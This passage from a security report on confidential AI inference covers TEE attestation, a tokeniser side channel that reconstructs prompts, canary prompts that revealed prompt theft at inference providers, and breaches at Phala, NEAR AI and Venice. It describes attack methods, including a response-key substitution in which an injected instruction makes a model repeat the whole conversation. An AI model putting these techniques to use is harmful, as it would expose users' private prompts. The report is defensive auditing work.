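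Blackwell GPUs, which Apple already uses on Google Cloud, can encrypt these links. In October 2026, Meta was still evaluating the GPUs. Meta did not say whether Blackwell would also encrypt the GPU's memory. Encrypted links would not have stopped TEE.fail's GPU attack, because the protected GPU never received the data.

An independent evaluation of NVIDIA's confidential mode has to cover both the attestation and the isolation of data inside the chip. Chuang and colleagues showed how an attacker could misuse a genuine attestation. Hess and colleagues examined whether Meta's CVMs checked the GPU's attestation but did not review NVIDIA's firmware or drivers. Neither team tested whether a GPU in confidential mode isolates its data from a hostile host.

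### Missing protection against Spectre

Some attacks on the hardware need only software on the host. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces can remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre attacks provoke wrong guesses and measure those traces to learn secrets.

Hess and colleagues found that the kernel in Meta's CVMs lacked protection against two variants of Spectre (TOB-WAPI-25). The CVM's encryption libraries relied on the kernel, the compiler and the hardware for this protection. The reviewers did not attempt an attack and rated the finding informational. Meta added the recommended kernel settings. The measurement covers the kernel's startup settings, so a researcher with the CVM image can confirm that the added settings are present and belong to the release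 that phones accept.

Meta still used a version of OpenSSL with a known timing flaw in its signature code (TOB-WAPI-24). Meta said the latest version was significantly slower and that nobody had shown a relevant way to exploit the flaw. The reviewers advised Meta to assess such flaws separately for its CVMs, because a leak that matters little on an ordinary server can be serious when the attacker controls the host.

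### Reading a prompt from the tokeniser's memory use

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. It looks up pieces of text in a table, so the memory locations it reads depend on what the user wrote. The host cannot read the table's entries, but it may be able to tell which ones the tokeniser uses.

In 2025, Hess and colleagues warned about this leak in Private Processing (TOB-WAPI-26). Existing tools let a hostile AMD host run a CVM one instruction at a time and watch its cache use. The tokeniser's table also had a predictable layout, which made it easier to match a location in it to a token. The reviewers did not try the attack and rated the finding informational. Meta left the finding open while it followed further research.

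In May 2026, researchers presented a working attack of this type, TDXRay, against CVMs on Intel processors. According to *OTRO* (2026), the attacker first sends the service known prompts to find where the tokeniser keeps its table entries. These locations stay the same until the program restarts, so the attacker can then reconstruct other people's prompts by watching which locations the tokeniser accesses. The attack identifies each memory access to within 64 bytes. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90 percent similar to the originals, even though the CVM's memory remained encrypted throughout.

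TDXRay requires control of the host but no soldering or stolen key, and the attestation remains genuine. Apple includes the host's software in its checks on Google Cloud, which should help because an attacker would have to run the spying tool without changing the attestation results.

The demonstration used Intel hardware, so it does not prove that the same attack works against WhatsApp. But AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) did not claim that AMD processors prevent such leaks. It said the techniques were already known and outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The informational rating from 2025 now looks too low for a service that promises to keep prompts hidden from whoever controls the host.

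Hess and colleagues suggested rearranging the table for every message, or running the tokeniser on the phone so that the server receives only numbers. *OTRO* proposes oblivious memory, which makes a program's pattern of memory accesses independent of the input and so hides which entry it needs. Turning off simultaneous multithreading, as Meta has done, can slow the leak but doesn't stop it.

A reviewer can test for the leak without reconstructing anyone's prompt. On a test machine, the reviewer sends prompts of the same length but with different words and records which parts of memory the tokeniser uses. If the pattern consistently changes with the words, the host can learn something about the text.

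## Checking services in production

An audit covers only the version of a service that the reviewers examined. Meta's CVM images expire after three weeks, so a month after a review, phones may connect only to software the reviewers never saw. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the live service to find out whether it still meets its security and privacy claims.

### Monitoring attestations

An outsider can do much of this work by repeating five steps:

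1. Request attestations from the live service at irregular times, with a new nonce each time, using several accounts and networks.
2. Save all the evidence, including the signed report, the certificates, the nonce, the connection's public key and the log entries.
3. Compare each measurement with the releases the provider has published.
4. For every new release, read what changed in the code, the outside components and the settings.
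5. Look for any route by which a prompt could reach a model without passing through the attested machine.

Researchers have to repeat the first step many times because each request reaches only one of many servers. If a share p of the servers is misconfigured and each check reaches one at random, the chance that n checks all miss the problem is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If one server in 100 is bad, a single check has a 99 percent chance of missing it, but the chance that 300 checks all miss it is only about 5 percent. The chance of missing it is higher if the provider can recognise the tester's requests and send them to a good server, so those requests should look like any other customer's.

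The archive is useful if someone later discovers a flaw. For example, if a chip's attestation key turns out to be stolen, researchers can look up which servers presented that chip's certificate, and when. Two researchers can also compare archives to see whether the provider showed them different logs.

The tester's last step, which is easy to forget, is to confirm that the attested machine holds the key that decrypts the prompt. An attestation proves that a protected machine exists, but an old entry point, a testing mode or a backup server may handle some of the service's traffic. Customers who go through an aggregator, a company that passes requests on to many providers, cannot confirm this unless the aggregator forwards the evidence or does the check for them.

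Miller hosts a public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, that re-verifies several providers' attestations every day and scores them on eight layers of protection. The daily check is automatic, but the overall verdicts also depend on questions a program can't answer, such as whether the service has a backdoor or a debugging path.

### Planting fake secrets in prompts

Testers can use canaries to detect prompt theft, which attestations don't reveal. Canaries are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a simple version, in which decoy servers offer files that seem to contain passwords for an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A thief who tries one of the passwords there sets off an alert.

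In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore applied the idea to AI services. Dragos, the industrial security company where Moore is chief research officer, sent about two million prompts to widely used services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web link and credentials, such as an AWS key. The keys were real but opened only empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

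Dragos also mapped the routes that prompts took. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. When Dragos sent slightly malformed requests, each router wrapped the next router's error in its own error message. On several hundred of about 2,000 routes, Dragos found a system it could not identify.

#### Stolen keys

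Attackers had been stealing data from three providers, in one case since mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the largest theft. Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attackers stole every request sent in those periods and sometimes tested the keys within hours.

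This is strong evidence, because nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys and each had gone to only one provider. It is less clear where inside the provider the theft took place. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker copied traffic as it arrived. But a thief who read a log of incoming requests, including rejected ones, would have obtained the same keys.

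In the other two thefts, some of the stolen prompts had a zero-data-retention flag, which can't stop an intruder from copying a prompt on arrival. The provider handled real customers' requests alongside the canary prompts, so the attackers almost certainly stole customer requests too, though the number can't be determined from the canary prompts.

Other leaks happened without an intruder. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the job, sellers switched on logging and read customers' prompts. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A router's operator had also been forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them, but told Dragos that this has stopped.

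#### Opened links

An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software often opens links automatically. The Hacker News reports that from July to October, a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the planted links in over half of the test prompts meant for its models. It opened the links in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has given a possible explanation for behaviour like this, though Dragos has not said whether MiniMax is the lab it meant. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in a log and visited some of them. It found no sign that the rest of any prompt had reached outsiders, and it has deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the routes it identified. But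 some of the requests were marked for zero retention, and storing their links meant retaining part of the prompt. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat any secrets they had sent to three of those models as leaked.

One planted link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Dragos concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. A stored list of links, like the one MiniMax describes, would also explain the post, but in either case someone had kept private data for more than three weeks.

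#### When no alarm sounds

A canary that raises no alarm proves much less. A thief may recognise the planted key or never try it, and an operator who reads prompts out of curiosity would not use it.

If a provider leaks one request in 100 and the thief tries one stolen key in ten, each prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of raising an alarm. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts without an alarm to rule out such a leak with 95 percent confidence. The test cannot detect a leak if the thief never uses the keys.

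### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter is an aggregator that sends customers' requests to many outside providers. On November 22, 2026, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected. It also stopped offering 125 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model) as zero-retention options, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

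OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos' method to run canary tests continuously, and is checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. An endpoint has to pass validation before it regains its zero-retention label. This is an improvement, because the label used to depend on the provider's word. But OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so the public could not judge whether it had removed the right ones.

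Miller reports that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Dragos has not named its three breached providers either, and KBY Technologies notes that neither company says whether the two groups are the same.

### Phala's developer bypass mode

Phala runs all the inference it sells inside TEEs, which should have kept prompts from an intruder, but Miller found that the breached server was in a developer bypass mode, a test setting that leaves out normal protections. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect.

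The promise that only attested code inside the TEE could read a prompt was broken. The TEE itself did not fail, and Miller thinks it should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

People outside the company had reported similar problems before. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. By May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* had failed Phala's models on its test for backdoors and debugging paths. These reports may not have concerned the same server, but they gave customers good reason to ask which mode Phala's servers were in.

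Phala lost most of its traffic because of the breach. OpenRouter had been sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day and has sent none since November 11.

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier attack that year. A flaw in the company's cloud interface let an attacker add a malicious startup script to some customers' CVMs on or before June 1. The script may have read decrypted settings, which often include passwords. The dstack measurement covers startup scripts, so a customer who regularly compared attestations with the approved version should have noticed the change, though perhaps only after the script had run.

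### NEAR AI's open control route

NEAR AI runs open models inside TEEs with SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. SGLang has control routes, which are web addresses that administrators use to manage the server. One of them loads new model weights and can run code contained in the data it receives. An administrator should protect it with a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI's configuration files never set one.

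Only NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that receives outside requests, kept outsiders from reaching these routes. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used a bug in the proxy to get a request through and then ran malicious code on the model server.

In NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the company lists what the attacker reached:

- Names, email addresses and some billing information belonging to about 100 users of an older chat product.
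- The chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE.
- Two customers' access keys, which appeared in logs.
- Possibly the requests that passed through the server on November 8, including confidential ones.

The last item broke the service's central promise that nobody outside the TEE can read a confidential prompt. The hardware kept the host out of the CVM's memory, as designed, but the attacker's code was running inside the CVM, where prompts are readable. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

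NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang, which it says it has reported to the project and fixed on its own servers. It doesn't mention the missing password or the bug in its proxy. Other companies that use SGLang would learn more from Miller's account, since they can check their own passwords. NEAR AI also says requests could have been exposed only on November 8, but Miller says the attack may have started as early as November 6.

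### Venice's replaceable response key

Venice is a reseller that passes its customers' encrypted prompts to TEE providers such as NEAR AI and Phala. Venice handles every request, so its end-to-end encryption has to protect requests from Venice itself. In November 2026, a researcher who uses the name KTibow showed that it did not fully do so.

The customer's app encrypts the prompt with a key that belongs to the protected machine. It also sends a public key of its own, which the machine uses to encrypt the answer. That response key travels in a header, a labelled field attached to the request, outside the encryption. Miller explains that Venice's server rewrites this header on every request, so an insider or an intruder there could do the following:

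1. Replace the customer's response key with another one.
2. Forward the prompt, which remains encrypted.
3. Receive an answer that the protected machine has encrypted with the substituted key.
4. Decrypt and read the answer, encrypt it again with the customer's real key, and send it on.

The customer would see a normal answer. KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, and the answer would then contain the customer's messages too.

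The TEE ran its software as written, but that software encrypted the answer with whichever key arrived in the header. This broke the promise that the reseller could not read the conversation. Miller describes what an insider could have done but reports no case of anyone doing it.

To close the gap, the app could put the response key inside the encrypted prompt, and the protected machine could reject any request that someone had added text to. Oblivious HTTP avoids sending a response key because both sides derive it from the secret used to encrypt the request.

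### Which checks would have caught each flaw

| Check | Phala | NEAR AI | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing attestations with published releases | Only if it also covers testing modes | No, because the server had started with approved software | No, because the approved software contained the flaw |
| Planting canaries in prompts | Yes, if the thief uses them | Only if the attacker had used a stolen secret | Only if somebody had exploited the flaw and used a secret |
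| Calling every control route without a password | Not relevant | Yes, from inside the service's network | Not relevant |
| Changing each unencrypted field on the way to the server | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes |
| Tracing a request through every machine that handles it | Yes | It would show that only the proxy guards the routes | It would show that Venice can replace the key |

Calling NEAR AI's control routes from outside would probably have given false reassurance, because the proxy blocked ordinary attempts. A tester would have to run the published configuration on a test machine and call the model server directly.

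A reviewer who read only the changes in each release could also have missed the problem. NEAR AI had never set the password, so no update would have shown its removal. A reviewer has to read the whole configuration at least once and look for missing protections.

The two services' ratings on Miller's dashboard show the limits of monitoring. The dashboard rated NEAR AI higher than Phala, partly because NEAR AI publishes each configuration change on a blockchain. The rating was based on the assumption that the client, like hermes-agent, refuses a new configuration until its developers have reviewed it. These measures help protect against secret changes, but the attacker exploited a configuration that was already public.

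### What volunteer reviewers saw and missed

Most people who look for such flaws in these smaller services are volunteers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software, zkSecurity's audit of dstack, and of no bug bounty that covers private inference at these providers. The volunteers work from public source code and attestations, so they can examine every release, which few companies would pay an auditor to do.

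The most persistent reviewer is teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service. It has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all. It noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that the proxy was their only protection from outside access.

In its account of the incident, teemoon admits that its audits "recorded the open door" but missed that one of the routes could run code and that a bug in the proxy let outside requests through. The attacker needed both the route and the bug.

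The missing password on the control routes was the part of the problem that teemoon did find. A password there would probably have stopped the attack even if nobody had discovered the bug in the proxy. NEAR AI could have added one in August without waiting for proof that its absence was dangerous. When a review finds that only one safeguard protects something important, the provider should treat that as a fault to fix.

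Four volunteer reviews since March had covered the code that contained the Venice flaw, and none of them found it. Miller wrote one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, the founder of a hackerspace, wrote two.

Four clean reviews sound like strong evidence, but how strong they are depends on whether the reviewers were likely to make the same mistake. Let p be the chance that a service has a serious flaw before anyone looks, and m the chance that a review misses it. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean review is:

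**p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)**

For new software, p, the chance of a serious flaw before any review, should be high. Trail of Bits found eight high-severity flaws in Private Processing, which a large company had prepared for launch. Suppose p is 80 percent and a review misses a serious flaw half the time. One clean review lowers the chance of a flaw only to 67 percent. Four independent clean reviews lower it to 20 percent, because all four would miss a flaw only one time in 16. But if all four reviewers use the same method and would miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 67 percent.

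The real numbers are unknown, but the Venice reviews probably resembled the last case. A reviewer who concentrates on whether an attestation is genuine can easily overlook a header that no attestation covers. A fifth review by the same method would add little, but one test that swapped the response key would have exposed the flaw.

A clean review is therefore evidence that the version examined resists the attacks the reviewer tried. Reviewers can make their work more useful by listing the version, the attacks, and the parts they did not examine, so that the next reviewer can start with those parts.
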